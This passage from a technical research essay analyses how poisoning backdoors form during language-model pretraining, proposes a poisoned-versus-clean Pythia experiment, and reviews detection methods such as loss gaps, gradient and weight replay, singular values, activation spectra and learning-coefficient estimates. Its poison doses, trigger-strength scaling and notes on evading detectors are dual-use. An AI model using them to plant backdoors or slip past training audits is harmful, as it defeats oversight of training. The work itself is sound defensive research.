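and calls a point positive if f(x) is above zero. Training picks the w, β and c that give the smallest squared error.

If β is zero, only the linear part is left. Researchers call this lazy learning because the model keeps its initial features and only reweights them. The poisoned points tilt w slightly against the trigger direction, by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered point lies a distance α along that direction, so its score drops by an amount proportional to πα².

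In feature learning, the model can also turn u, the direction in which its squared term looks. Seddik and Seddik assume that u lines up with the trigger. The best β is then no longer zero. It is negative and proportional to πα², so the squared term barely affects ordinary points but pushes any point far along the trigger direction into the negative class. It has become a trigger detector. On a triggered point it contributes about βα²/2, which is proportional to πα⁴. For a fixed attack success rate, the trigger strength that the attacker needs is therefore

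$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(lazy learning)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(feature learning)}.$$

With 100 times less poison, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong against a lazy learner but only about 3.2 times as strong against a feature learner. In a test based on images of handwritten digits, with 1% poison and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without.

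The theory gives some hope for detection, because β is exactly zero without poison, so the trigger detector is a component that a clean model doesn't have. Ordinary tests probably miss the backdoor because overall clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π². The proof shows that accuracy on each class changes in proportion to π, but it rises for one class and falls for the other, so the changes cancel in the average. In this small model, a defender who scored the classes separately would have a better chance of detecting the backdoor.

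Real language models may not follow the π² rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) that, for a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum, damage to clean performance should generally grow as the square of the poison rate. But when they pretrained language models on randomly corrupted text, the damage grew as a non-integer power of the poison rate. They used much more poison than a backdoor needs and planted no trigger, so it is unclear how far this applies to backdoors.

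At least one real model seems to have a dedicated trigger detector. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model. Early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token's position, the middle layers carry it, and the final layer turns it into French words. This mechanism is more elaborate than one squared term. The analysis covers only the finished model, so it doesn't show when the parts formed.

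Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found. I don't think the formulas alone are quite enough to show that.

If the clean data grow twentyfold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, π falls by a factor of 20. A feature learner then needs a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, and a lazy learner one 4.5 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, and it worked about equally well at every size. The theory explains why dilution weakens the backdoor less than one might expect, but not why it seemed to have no effect in their experiments.

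It also doesn't predict whether the behaviour will appear gradually or abruptly, because it doesn't include training time. It gives the best possible weights for a given amount of poison, and with those weights attack success rises smoothly. If the clusters are far enough apart for 93% clean accuracy, and α is measured in units of the noise, attack success is 7% when πα⁴ is near 0, 22% at 1, 63% at 4 and 92% at 16. Each figure describes a separate, fully trained model, so together they don't show how attack success changes during training.

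The assumption that u already points at the trigger leaves out the step that matters most for timing, because in real training u has to turn toward the trigger first. The squared term is useful only if u overlaps with the trigger, and training does little to turn u while β is close to zero. This feedback could produce a long period of little change followed by a fast rise. Seddik and Seddik also trained u in one test, and it ended up mostly aligned with the trigger, but they don't report how quickly. Finding out whether the rise follows this pattern requires closely spaced checkpoints.

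### A protocol

The compromise design could look like this for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. The numbers are a starting point for a pilot run, and nobody has tested this exact schedule.

| Training steps | Contents of each batch | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 71,001–71,200 | Clean data only | Every 20 steps |
| 71,201–71,700 | One poisoned sequence, 1,023 clean ones | Every 10 steps |
| 71,701–74,700 | Clean data only | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps after the poison stops |

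The exposure step is 71,201. The 200 clean steps before it show how much a detector's readings vary when there is nothing to find. The 500 poisoned sequences are twice the number of documents that was enough to implant a gibberish backdoor, but a backdoor that switches the output language may need more. If the pilot never reaches the onset threshold, the researcher can raise the dose to two or five sequences per batch. A second run with ten fully poisoned batches, saved at every step, would check whether the measurements respond to a strong backdoor, though it leaves almost no time to detect the backdoor before the behaviour appears.

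The restart should load the optimiser's saved state along with the weights, as Souly and colleagues did. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which also injected text into Pythia checkpoints, used a fresh optimiser to test whether a model can memorise a sequence after seeing it once. A fresh optimiser has no record of the size of recent gradients, so its first few updates can move almost every weight by an unusually large amount. That may be acceptable in a study of memorisation, but here it would disturb the weights close to the exposure step, and a detector could easily wrongly flag the disturbance as the backdoor.

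The learning rate should continue on its original schedule too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% attack success fell from 90 to 20 as they raised the learning rate sixteenfold.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested whether Pythia models retain traces of the order in which they saw their training data. Traces of the first 70,000 steps were still detectable after another 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. Two runs with differently shuffled data will therefore differ in ways unrelated to the poison. The simplest solution is to follow Pythia's recorded order and poison the sequence already scheduled for each chosen slot. The paired clean run is then a continuation of the original training, and the researcher can check it against Pythia's published checkpoints at steps 72,000,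 73,000 and 74,000.

Those published checkpoints are too far apart for anything else. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which measured how strongly Pythia had memorised particular training sequences, had to treat the million or so sequences between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them all at once. The schedule above saves 72 checkpoints per run, about one terabyte at two bytes per weight.

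Souly and colleagues used three seeds, which is a sensible minimum. But in a resumed run, a new seed can change only which sequences carry the poison and where the trigger goes in the text. All the runs share the same first 71,000 steps, so they will probably vary less than models trained from scratch. Repeating the experiment from another restart point, or on smaller models trained from scratch, would give a better idea of how much the step at which the behaviour appears varies.

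### Comparison runs

If an alarm goes off in the poisoned run and not in the paired clean run, the poisoned documents caused it. But these documents differ from ordinary text in several ways, so a model could learn things from them other than the backdoor. Three further runs, each with the same slots, seeds and checkpoints, help to separate these possible effects.

| Run | What goes into the poisoned slots | What an alarm would suggest |
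|---|---|---|
| Paired clean run | The original English text | The detector responds to ordinary training |
| Trigger without payload | The same text with the trigger phrase added, continuing in English | It responds to a new phrase |
| Payload without trigger | The same text switching to German, with no phrase before the switch | It responds to German or to odd documents |
| Equally rare harmless skill | Text that uses an invented unit of length and converts it correctly | It responds to anything rare that the model learns |

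The paired clean run has to be compared at the same training step. Halder and colleagues did this by training poisoned and clean models with the same architecture, amount of data and schedule, then computing the relative rise in perplexity on the same clean text:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1.$$

A rise from 10.0 to 10.1 gives Δ = 0.01. They found that the effect of a given poison rate changed during training, so it would not be fair to compare a poisoned checkpoint from one step with a clean one from another.

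The run with the trigger alone could also use made-up phrases matched in length to the real trigger, like the fake triggers in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. Putting a fake phrase, followed by ordinary English, into the poisoned run itself would save money, but it would also teach the model to ignore phrases that resemble the trigger. This would raise near-trigger accuracy and make the backdoor more precise.

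The run with the payload alone will probably change the model too. After training on 500 documents that switch to German for no visible reason, the model may sometimes switch as well, so the researcher should also score its clean accuracy. If the detector gives the same reading in this run as in the poisoned run, it has detected that the model learned to switch languages, but not that a hidden condition controls the switch.

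The run with the harmless skill is the hardest comparison for a detector to pass. A model learns a great many rare things during pretraining, and many are conditional in the same way as a backdoor: when a certain term appears, a certain kind of text follows. A detector that flagged each of them would produce far too many false alarms to be useful. But it isn't obvious that a detector should be able to tell the backdoor from the harmless skill. Switching to German after three Latin words does no more harm than converting an invented unit, and the model may well learn both in the same way. However, the unit conversion fits the surrounding text, while the language switch overrides it. If a detector separates the two runs, that difference is the first explanation to test.

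With three seeds each, the poisoned run and its four comparisons add up to 15 runs of 3,700 steps, or 55,500 steps, about 39% of a full Pythia pretraining run. A researcher who doesn't have enough compute for this could use a smaller Pythia model, which seems better than dropping the comparisons.

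## Looking for the backdoor in losses, gradients, weights and activations

Each run leaves a log of its training steps and a series of saved checkpoints, from which a researcher can calculate several simple statistics with little compute. The table lists how a backdoor should affect each statistic when one sequence in a batch of 1,024 is poisoned. These are mostly predictions based on how training works. The experiments described below used image classifiers, fine-tuned language models or finished models, not a series of pretraining checkpoints.

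| Statistic | Expected effect of a backdoor | Does it need the trigger? | Does it survive dilution by clean data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of a batch | A tiny rise when the poison arrives, which fades as the model learns | No | No |
| Loss on triggered text | A steady fall as the model learns the payload | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient norm (the overall size of a step's gradient) | A rise while the poison is still surprising | No | Only if poison fills much of the batch |
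| Weight change between checkpoints | A small push in a consistent direction | No | Only if someone can replay the same steps without the poison |
| Singular values of weight matrices | One new or larger value | No | Only if the backdoor changes the matrix strongly |
| Activation spectra | Extra variation in one direction | No, but some of the text must contain it | Only if triggered text is a fair share of the sample |

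### Loss

A language-switch backdoor affects the loss on very few tokens. Once a text has changed to German, the preceding German words make more German likely, with or without a backdoor. Most of the loss from the switch is therefore on the first German word after the trigger.

Suppose the model learns to give that word a probability of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000. The word's loss falls from 9.2 to 2.3. But a batch has about 2.1 million tokens, so the batch's average loss falls by 6.9/2,097,152, or about 0.000003. If the average loss of a sequence typically varies by 0.3 (an invented but modest figure), the average of 1,024 sequences varies by 0.3/√1,024 ≈ 0.009 from batch to batch, which is almost 3,000 times the drop from learning the word.

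Gibberish should be easier to see in the loss because every token is surprising. If learning the backdoor lowers the loss by 4 on each of 650 random tokens, the batch average falls by about 0.0012. That is still well below the noise, but it is nearly 400 times the effect of the language switch. This is another reason not to judge a detector on gibberish alone.

With the trigger, the researcher can avoid the averaging problem. The useful quantity is the gap

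$$D = L(\text{German text without the trigger}) - L(\text{the same text after the trigger}),$$

measured on the first few German tokens. It should be close to zero in a clean checkpoint and grow as the backdoor forms. It can also grow before the behaviour is common. If the probability of switching rises from 0.1% to 5%, D rises by about 3.9, but the attack success rate is still only 5%. This is probably the most sensitive cheap measurement available, though it is trigger-aware.

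Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a loss test that doesn't use the real trigger. They report that a backdoored model learns a new backdoor more easily than a clean model does. Their test therefore gives a suspect model and a clean one examples with made-up triggers, and flags the suspect model if its loss is lower by more than a set threshold. The paired clean run could supply the clean model at every checkpoint. But the test probably works best when the made-up payload resembles the real one, and a monitor would have no way to arrange that.

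### Following each training sample's loss

Recording the loss of every training sample separately also avoids the averaging problem. A simple version looks for samples whose loss falls unusually fast, since a trigger is often an easy shortcut to the answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), found that this rule is unreliable. Poisoned samples had lower losses than clean ones with an ordinary image trigger, but often had higher losses when the trigger worked only on images from one class. Their losses were always higher with Narcissus, an attack that adds a subtle pattern to images and leaves their labels correct.

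Their method, Telltale, looks at the whole course of a sample's loss instead. It has four steps:

1. Train a model normally and record each sample's loss in every epoch (a full pass through the data). Keep training for a while after the validation loss levels off, and discard the losses from before that point.
2. Compress each remaining series with a small neural network, to reduce noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a series as a sum of regular oscillations.
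4. Group samples with similar results, using a clustering algorithm that can find a single group if the data are clean.

For a series z₀, …, z_{T−1}, the Fourier transform is

$$Z_k = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} z_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/T}.$$

The size of Z_k gives the strength of the oscillation with k cycles, and its angle gives the timing. A sample with losses 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and one with losses 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 have the same average, so Z₀ is 0.8 for both. But Z₂ is 0 for the steady sample and 0.4 for the alternating one, so the transform separates them.

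Gao and colleagues explain the difference between clean and poisoned samples by saying that the model learns two tasks, the ordinary one and the backdoor, and that the losses on them fluctuate differently. They don't identify a particular frequency that gives poison away. Because the transform acts on the compressed series, its frequencies may not correspond to simple oscillations in the loss anyway. Still, the step clearly matters. In one test on images, removing it cut the share of poisoned samples found to 83.3% and raised the share of clean samples wrongly flagged to 40.1%. With the full method, the results were:

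| Task | Trigger | Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Small patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Classifying images | Patch that works only on aeroplanes | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Classifying images | Narcissus pattern | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Judging film reviews | Misspelled word | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
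| Classifying questions | The word "Do" at the start | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Recognising spoken digits | Inserted noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Estimating age from a photo | White square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

Some of Telltale's results are worse than the paper's abstract claims, which is that it found at least 95.52% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones in all tests. It found less than 95.52% of the poisoned samples in the spoken-digit test. It also wrongly flagged 1.24% of an entirely clean image dataset, and 1.97% of the clean samples when the attacker had designed the poison to blend in.

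These results are strong, and the method works without knowing the trigger. But it inspects training data rather than a finished checkpoint and outputs a list of suspicious samples, so someone who has only the model can't use it.

It would also be hard to apply during pretraining, where a model usually sees each document only about once. The researcher could create a series by measuring every document's loss at each of the protocol's 72 checkpoints. The 500 poisoned batches contain 512,000 sequences, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, so this would take as much compute as 72 × 500/3 = 12,000 training steps, more than three times the length of the run. A 1% sample would be feasible but would contain only about five poisoned sequences, hardly enough to form a cluster.

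Telltale wouldn't give early warning in its present form, because it discards the losses from the period when the model learns the backdoor. In the test with the small patch, it kept only the losses from epochs 93 to 120. When Gao and colleagues used the full series of losses, the share of poisoned images found fell from 99.90% to 90.21%.

### Gradients and weight changes

Because a batch's gradient is an average, one unusual sequence has little effect on its norm. Suppose that every clean sequence has a gradient of size G and that these gradients point in unrelated directions. The squared norm of the average over N sequences is then about G²/N. If one sequence has a gradient k times as large, the squared norm rises by a fraction

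$$\frac{k^2-1}{N}.$$

For k = 3 and N = 1,024, this is 0.8%, or about 0.4% in the norm itself. Ordinary batches could easily differ by more than that. Real gradients also point partly in the same direction, which makes the clean part larger and the relative effect even smaller.

In a fully poisoned batch, nearly all the gradients push the model towards the same behaviour, so they add up instead of cancelling. The gradient norm should therefore jump at the first such batch and fall as the model learns. This makes it a reasonable way to detect poisoning in the dense comparison run, but probably not in the sparse one, and it would also rise for a batch full of computer code or damaged text. The norm has to be taken from the training log or recomputed on the original batch, because a checkpoint's gradient on clean text gives little information about a poisoned document that isn't in that text.

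Weight change faces a similar problem. The usual measure is the distance between two checkpoints,

$$\lVert w_{t+m} - w_t \rVert,$$

the square root of the summed squared changes in all the weights. The optimisers used for language models largely fix the size of each step through the learning rate, so poison mainly alters the direction of the change and hardly affects the distance. Over many steps, a push that always points the same way grows in proportion to their number m, and random pushes grow only with √m. This favours comparing checkpoints that are further apart. But useful learning from clean text is also consistent, so a long, steady change isn't evidence of a backdoor.

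### Replaying a training step

Someone who knows exactly what data a training step should have used can calculate what the new weights should be. Proof-of-Training-Steps is based on this. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, designed it for an auditor who supervises a possibly dishonest trainer. Both start from the same weights. The trainer performs one step, then reports the new weights and the recipe, which includes the batch, the optimiser's settings and the random seed. The auditor repeats the step with that recipe and accepts it if

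$$\lVert w^{\text{auditor}}_{t+1} - w^{\text{trainer}}_{t+1} \rVert < \varepsilon.$$

The threshold ε comes from the distances between repeated honest runs, which can differ slightly because of randomness and rounding.

To save time, the auditor updates only the last layers and freezes the rest. This works for a single step because the gradient of the last layers depends on the earlier layers' weights before the step, which are the same for both parties. After several steps, the trainer's earlier layers differ from the auditor's frozen ones. Seddik and colleagues tested one model with up to four steps between checks and found that detection got worse as the number of steps grew.

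The protocol was tested by fine-tuning four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The trainer declared a clean batch but secretly used one in which at least 10% of the samples were poisoned. For three of the models, checking only the output layer revealed a clear difference at 10% poison. For Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was clear only at 50%, though checking a few more layers revealed smaller amounts. The check was up to three times faster than the training step. When the trainer ran three undeclared poisoned steps, the difference was more than three times as large as for one.

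The protocol doesn't use the trigger. Dilution should also matter less than it does for the plain weight change, because both parties process the same clean data and its effects cancel. In principle, even one swapped sequence in 1,024 should be detectable if it changes the weights by more than the rounding error. Seddik and colleagues didn't test anything close to that, and they list pretraining, larger models and auditors with different hardware among the untested or unsupported cases.

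The more serious limitation is that the protocol checks whether the trainer told the truth, and an honest trainer can still produce a backdoored model. If poisoned web pages enter the declared data unnoticed, the auditor replays the same poison, gets the same weights and accepts the step. The auditor would also accept the step if dangerous behaviour arose from ordinary data. Replaying is still a good way to measure the effect of a planted backdoor. The researcher can run the next step twice from the same checkpoint, once with the poisoned batch and once with the clean one, and attribute the difference to the swapped sequence.

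Rachapudi and colleagues make a different criticism, that Proof-of-Training-Steps treats early poisoning as normal and misses backdoors inserted after the initial training. This criticism depends on their description of the method, which they say periodically fine-tunes checkpoints on clean data and looks for drift in the weights. If it worked that way, poison present from the start could become part of the baseline.

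In the original paper, however, the auditor repeats the declared step from the immediately preceding checkpoint, using the declared data, and doesn't learn what is normal from the trainer's early steps. A swapped batch therefore goes through the same comparison at step 1 as at step 100,000. The criticism is mistaken as stated, but the protocol has two related gaps. If the starting checkpoint already contains a backdoor, the auditor accepts it anyway. And an auditor who checks only a random selection of steps, which Seddik and colleagues allow, can miss poison in the others.

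### Singular values and other weight statistics

A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. A simple backdoor might make a layer respond to one new input direction v, the trigger, by writing one output direction u. The new matrix would then be

$$W' = W + s\,u v^{\top},$$

where s is the strength of the association. It would be convenient if s simply appeared as an extra singular value, but this happens only if s is large enough. If W is an n × n matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, a standard result in random matrix theory puts its largest singular value at about 2σ√n. The added part changes that value noticeably only if s exceeds σ√n, and the largest value is then about s + σ²n/s.

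The 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model has layers with n = 4,096. With an invented σ of 0.02, σ√n is 1.28:

| Strength of the backdoor, s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 4.41 |

A backdoor with s = 1 would not change the largest singular value. Trained matrices are harder to search than random ones because their ordinary structure already produces large singular values. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint would help, since the singular values of W_{t+m} − W_t reflect only what changed between the two checkpoints, but those changes would still include everything else the model learned in those steps.

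The best evidence on finished models comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that asked teams to tell poisoned models from clean ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that computes dozens of statistics for each layer, including the mean, spread, extremes and singular values of its weights. An ordinary classifier, trained on models known to be clean or poisoned, then uses these statistics to predict whether new models are poisoned.

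The method's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.95 for language-processing models and 0.95 and 0.99 in two rounds of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It was 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 in three rounds of malware detectors, and 0.75 in object detection. Evaluating all the models in a round took less than an hour, except in object detection, where it took about 34 hours.

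However, detection got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small weight changes, while a small one needs larger changes that stand out. They advise caution, because larger models also yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference set and is much less effective on large, complex ones.

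Training a classifier on dozens of statistics per layer would take far more example models than the three poisoned and twelve comparison runs proposed above. Counting each checkpoint as a separate model wouldn't solve this, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are almost identical. A classifier trained on checkpoints from before and after the poison could also score well just by recognising how far training had progressed. The individual statistics are still worth plotting against the paired clean run, but a high AUC on finished models is weak evidence that they would work as an alarm during pretraining.

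### Activations and the timing of the search

Activations, the numbers that a model computes while reading a text, offer a more direct view of the trigger's effect. The researcher collects hidden states from many texts and finds the directions in which they vary most. If the trigger shifts the hidden state by a vector δ, and a share π of the texts contain it, the covariance matrix (which records variation in every direction) becomes

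$$\Sigma' = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^{\top}.$$

Suppose the shift is ten times as large as the ordinary standard deviation in that direction. The variance there rises from 1 to 10 if 10% of the texts contain triggers, to about 2 if 1% do, and to 1.1 if 0.1% do. Without any triggered texts, the variance doesn't rise, however strong the backdoor is. A researcher can use this method without knowing the trigger by running it on the actual training data, but at one poisoned sequence in 1,024, the extra variance would probably be hard to detect among directions with more variance, such as those for topic or language.

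Earlier methods of this kind examined one class of images at a time, which reduces such unrelated variation, but ordinary text has no equivalent labels. Gao and colleagues point out that one attack defeats several of these methods by training on some triggered samples with correct labels, which brings the activations of poisoned and clean samples closer together.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (November 2025) followed activations through training with a different measure. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

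$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, which equals log n when X has n equally likely values, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

The study tracked I(X;T), the information that the last hidden layer T keeps about the input X. If T's activations reveal exactly which of eight equally likely images the model saw, I(X;T) is log 8 ≈ 2.08. The study also tracked I(T;Y_pred), the information that T carries about the model's own prediction, and treated it as a measure of the model's confidence.

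The study divides training into four phases: early learning, when I(X;T) rises quickly; transition, near its peak; compression, when I(X;T) falls as the model discards details it doesn't need; and convergence, when training settles. With a visible patch on 10% of the images, the model kept more information about poisoned inputs than clean ones, apparently because it encoded both the patch and the original picture. With a faint image blended over the whole picture, I(X;T) for poisoned samples fell almost to zero, as if the model had kept only the trigger. A detector therefore can't look only for unusually high or only for unusually low I(X;T).

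Dilution was a problem here too. At 1% poison, I(X;T) for the whole target class ended up nearly the same as for clean classes. The poisoned samples still behaved differently when measured separately, but using this for monitoring would require first knowing which samples were poisoned.

The evidence comes from two kinds of image classifier trained on small pictures of objects and house numbers, and the paper leaves open whether the findings extend to language models. The measurement is also awkward to transfer. In an ordinary, deterministic network, I(X;T) is constant for a fixed set of distinct inputs, so the researchers added noise inside the model throughout training. The existing Pythia checkpoints were trained without such noise. Each measurement also requires training a second network to estimate the mutual information, which takes much more compute than the other statistics in this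 section.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) suggests that the signal depends on when the model is tested. Its spectral probe, which looks for triggered inputs along the direction of greatest variation, separated them from clean inputs well at partial convergence but poorly at full convergence. Testing only the finished model could therefore miss a backdoor that was easy to detect halfway through its formation. The researcher should compute these statistics at every checkpoint, including those before the attack success rate rises. With 72 checkpoints and several statistics, some readings will look unusual by chance, so the researcher has to fix the alarm rule in advance, as with the onset threshold.

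## Looking for the backdoor with the learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) roughly measures how many directions of change in the weights would harm the model's predictions. Researchers have used it to find turning points in training that barely show in the loss, without deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a promising way to detect a backdoor without knowing the trigger, because a backdoor should make the loss depend on weights that didn't matter before. But researchers estimate the LLC from an average over text, so rare poison may be as hard to detect with it as with the batch loss.

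### From volume to a coefficient

In a model with one weight, w, whose loss is lowest at w = 0, we can measure how far w can move before the loss rises by more than a small tolerance ε. If the loss is w², w can lie anywhere between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near the bottom, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4).

| Tolerance ε | Interval if the loss is w² | Interval if the loss is w⁴ |
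|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance shrinks the first interval tenfold and the second only about threefold. With many weights, the interval becomes a volume, that of all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the checkpoint w*. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, it follows

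$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent λ is the LLC, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In simple cases the contributions of separate weights add up. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, which has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing, and a model with d weights has an LLC of at most d/2. Neural networks generally have far lower LLCs than this limit.

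Steepness doesn't affect the exponent. A loss of 100w² rises much faster than w², but its interval shrinks at the same rate, so its LLC is still 1/2. Ordinary measures of curvature would give the two losses very different values.

The LLC also has a meaning in terms of storage. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, show that to keep the loss within ε, someone rounding off the weights needs about

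$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits per weight. A model with a higher LLC has to be written down more precisely. If a backdoor is an extra thing for the weights to store, it should raise the LLC.

### The estimator and the sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large model. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator that disturbs the weights at random and records how much the loss rises:

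$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

Here L_n is the average loss over n samples of data, w* is the checkpoint, and 𝔼 is the average over disturbed weights w. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampling avoids high loss. The disturbed weights come from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Bigr),$$

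which favours weights with low loss that are close to the checkpoint. The localisation strength γ controls how close.

The one-weight examples show why this works. Without the γ term, the average of w² under this distribution is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

To draw samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

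$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\bigl(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\bigr) + \text{noise of variance } \eta,$$

where η is the step size and L_m is the loss on a small batch of m samples. The procedure is:

1. Start at the checkpoint and take one step, in which the gradient pushes the loss down, the γ term pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them in a random direction.
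2. Record the batch loss and repeat, usually for a few hundred or a few thousand steps.
3. Discard the early steps if the loss has not settled by then, and average the rest.
4. Run several such chains, subtract the checkpoint's own loss from their average, and multiply by nβ.

The estimate depends heavily on the settings. If η is too small, the chain ends before the estimate has converged, and if it is too large, the values diverge. If γ is too weak, the chain can move to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint's, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

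The most awkward setting to choose is nβ. Theory recommends β = 1/ln n, so with a million samples nβ would be about 72,000. In practice, researchers use far smaller values because SGLD behaves better with them, as Chen and Murfet (2025) note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. Hoogland and colleagues explain that a large nβ requires tiny steps, in which the gradient eventually outweighs the noise. They used m/ln m instead, where m is the batch size, which gives about 22 for their language model. Urdshals and colleagues chose 30 for the Pythia models, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also used 30 in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*.

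| Model | nβ | Chains × steps | Reported computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model, 3 million weights (Hoogland and colleagues) | About 22 | 20 × 200 | About 200 GPU-hours for all checkpoints |
| Small regression transformer (Carroll and colleagues) | 30 | 8 × 4,000 | About one TPU-hour per training run |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights (Urdshals and colleagues) | 30 | 4 × 100 | About 3.5 GPU-hours per estimate |

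The learning coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough γ, but they say that why this works is an open theoretical problem.

### Using plateaus to find stages

Hoogland and colleagues were the first to divide a transformer's training into developmental stages with the LLC. They trained a two-layer language model on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear function from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling.

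To find the plateaus automatically, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope reached zero, or came within a set tolerance of zero before growing again. They checked what the model had learned in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

| Steps | What changed in the language model |
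|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token, and the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

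An attention head is a component that lets the model draw on earlier tokens. The two kinds of head in the table work together to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. The model had therefore changed in a recognisable way in four of the five stages. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the run with five random seeds, the first four stages appeared every time. The fifth stage split into further stages in three of the five runs, but they gave this little weight because estimates late in training are noisy.

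The regression model, which went through five stages in all five of its runs, offers the closest parallel to hidden behaviour. During the third and fourth stages, it improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so an ordinary test would have missed the change. The LLC fell sharply over the same period, while statistics based on curvature picked up only one of the four boundaries between stages. However, many of the weights that scale the model's last layer collapsed to zero in those two stages, which Hoogland and colleagues think explains part of the fall. They expect only large changes, such as a new ability to learn from context, to show up as stages separated by plateaus. A few hundred poisoned documents are unlikely to reorganise a model that thoroughly.

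Their method would also need changing to work as an alarm. Each point on the smoothed curve depends on later checkpoints as well as earlier ones, and nobody can recognise a plateau until the curve has left it. A fair lead time would be measured from the first checkpoint at which a monitor could have recognised the plateau.

The logarithmic scale is also a problem because it compresses the poisoned steps so much. The 500 poisoned steps of the protocol for Pythia, from about 71,200 to 71,700, take up ln(71,700/71,200) ≈ 0.007 units, while the language model's second stage took up ln(6,500/900) ≈ 2. Smoothing suited to a stage that long would flatten out anything that happened during the poisoning. It would be better to compare the poisoned run with its paired clean run, step by step, than to look for plateaus.

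### Larger models and the accuracy of the estimates

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000, leaving out later ones because the original training runs appeared unstable. Except in the three smallest models, the LLC rose smoothly, without the distinct stages seen in the small language model. A sudden change caused by a backdoor would be easier to notice against a smooth curve, but large models also learn a great deal without any distinct change in the curve, so a backdoor might form unnoticed too.

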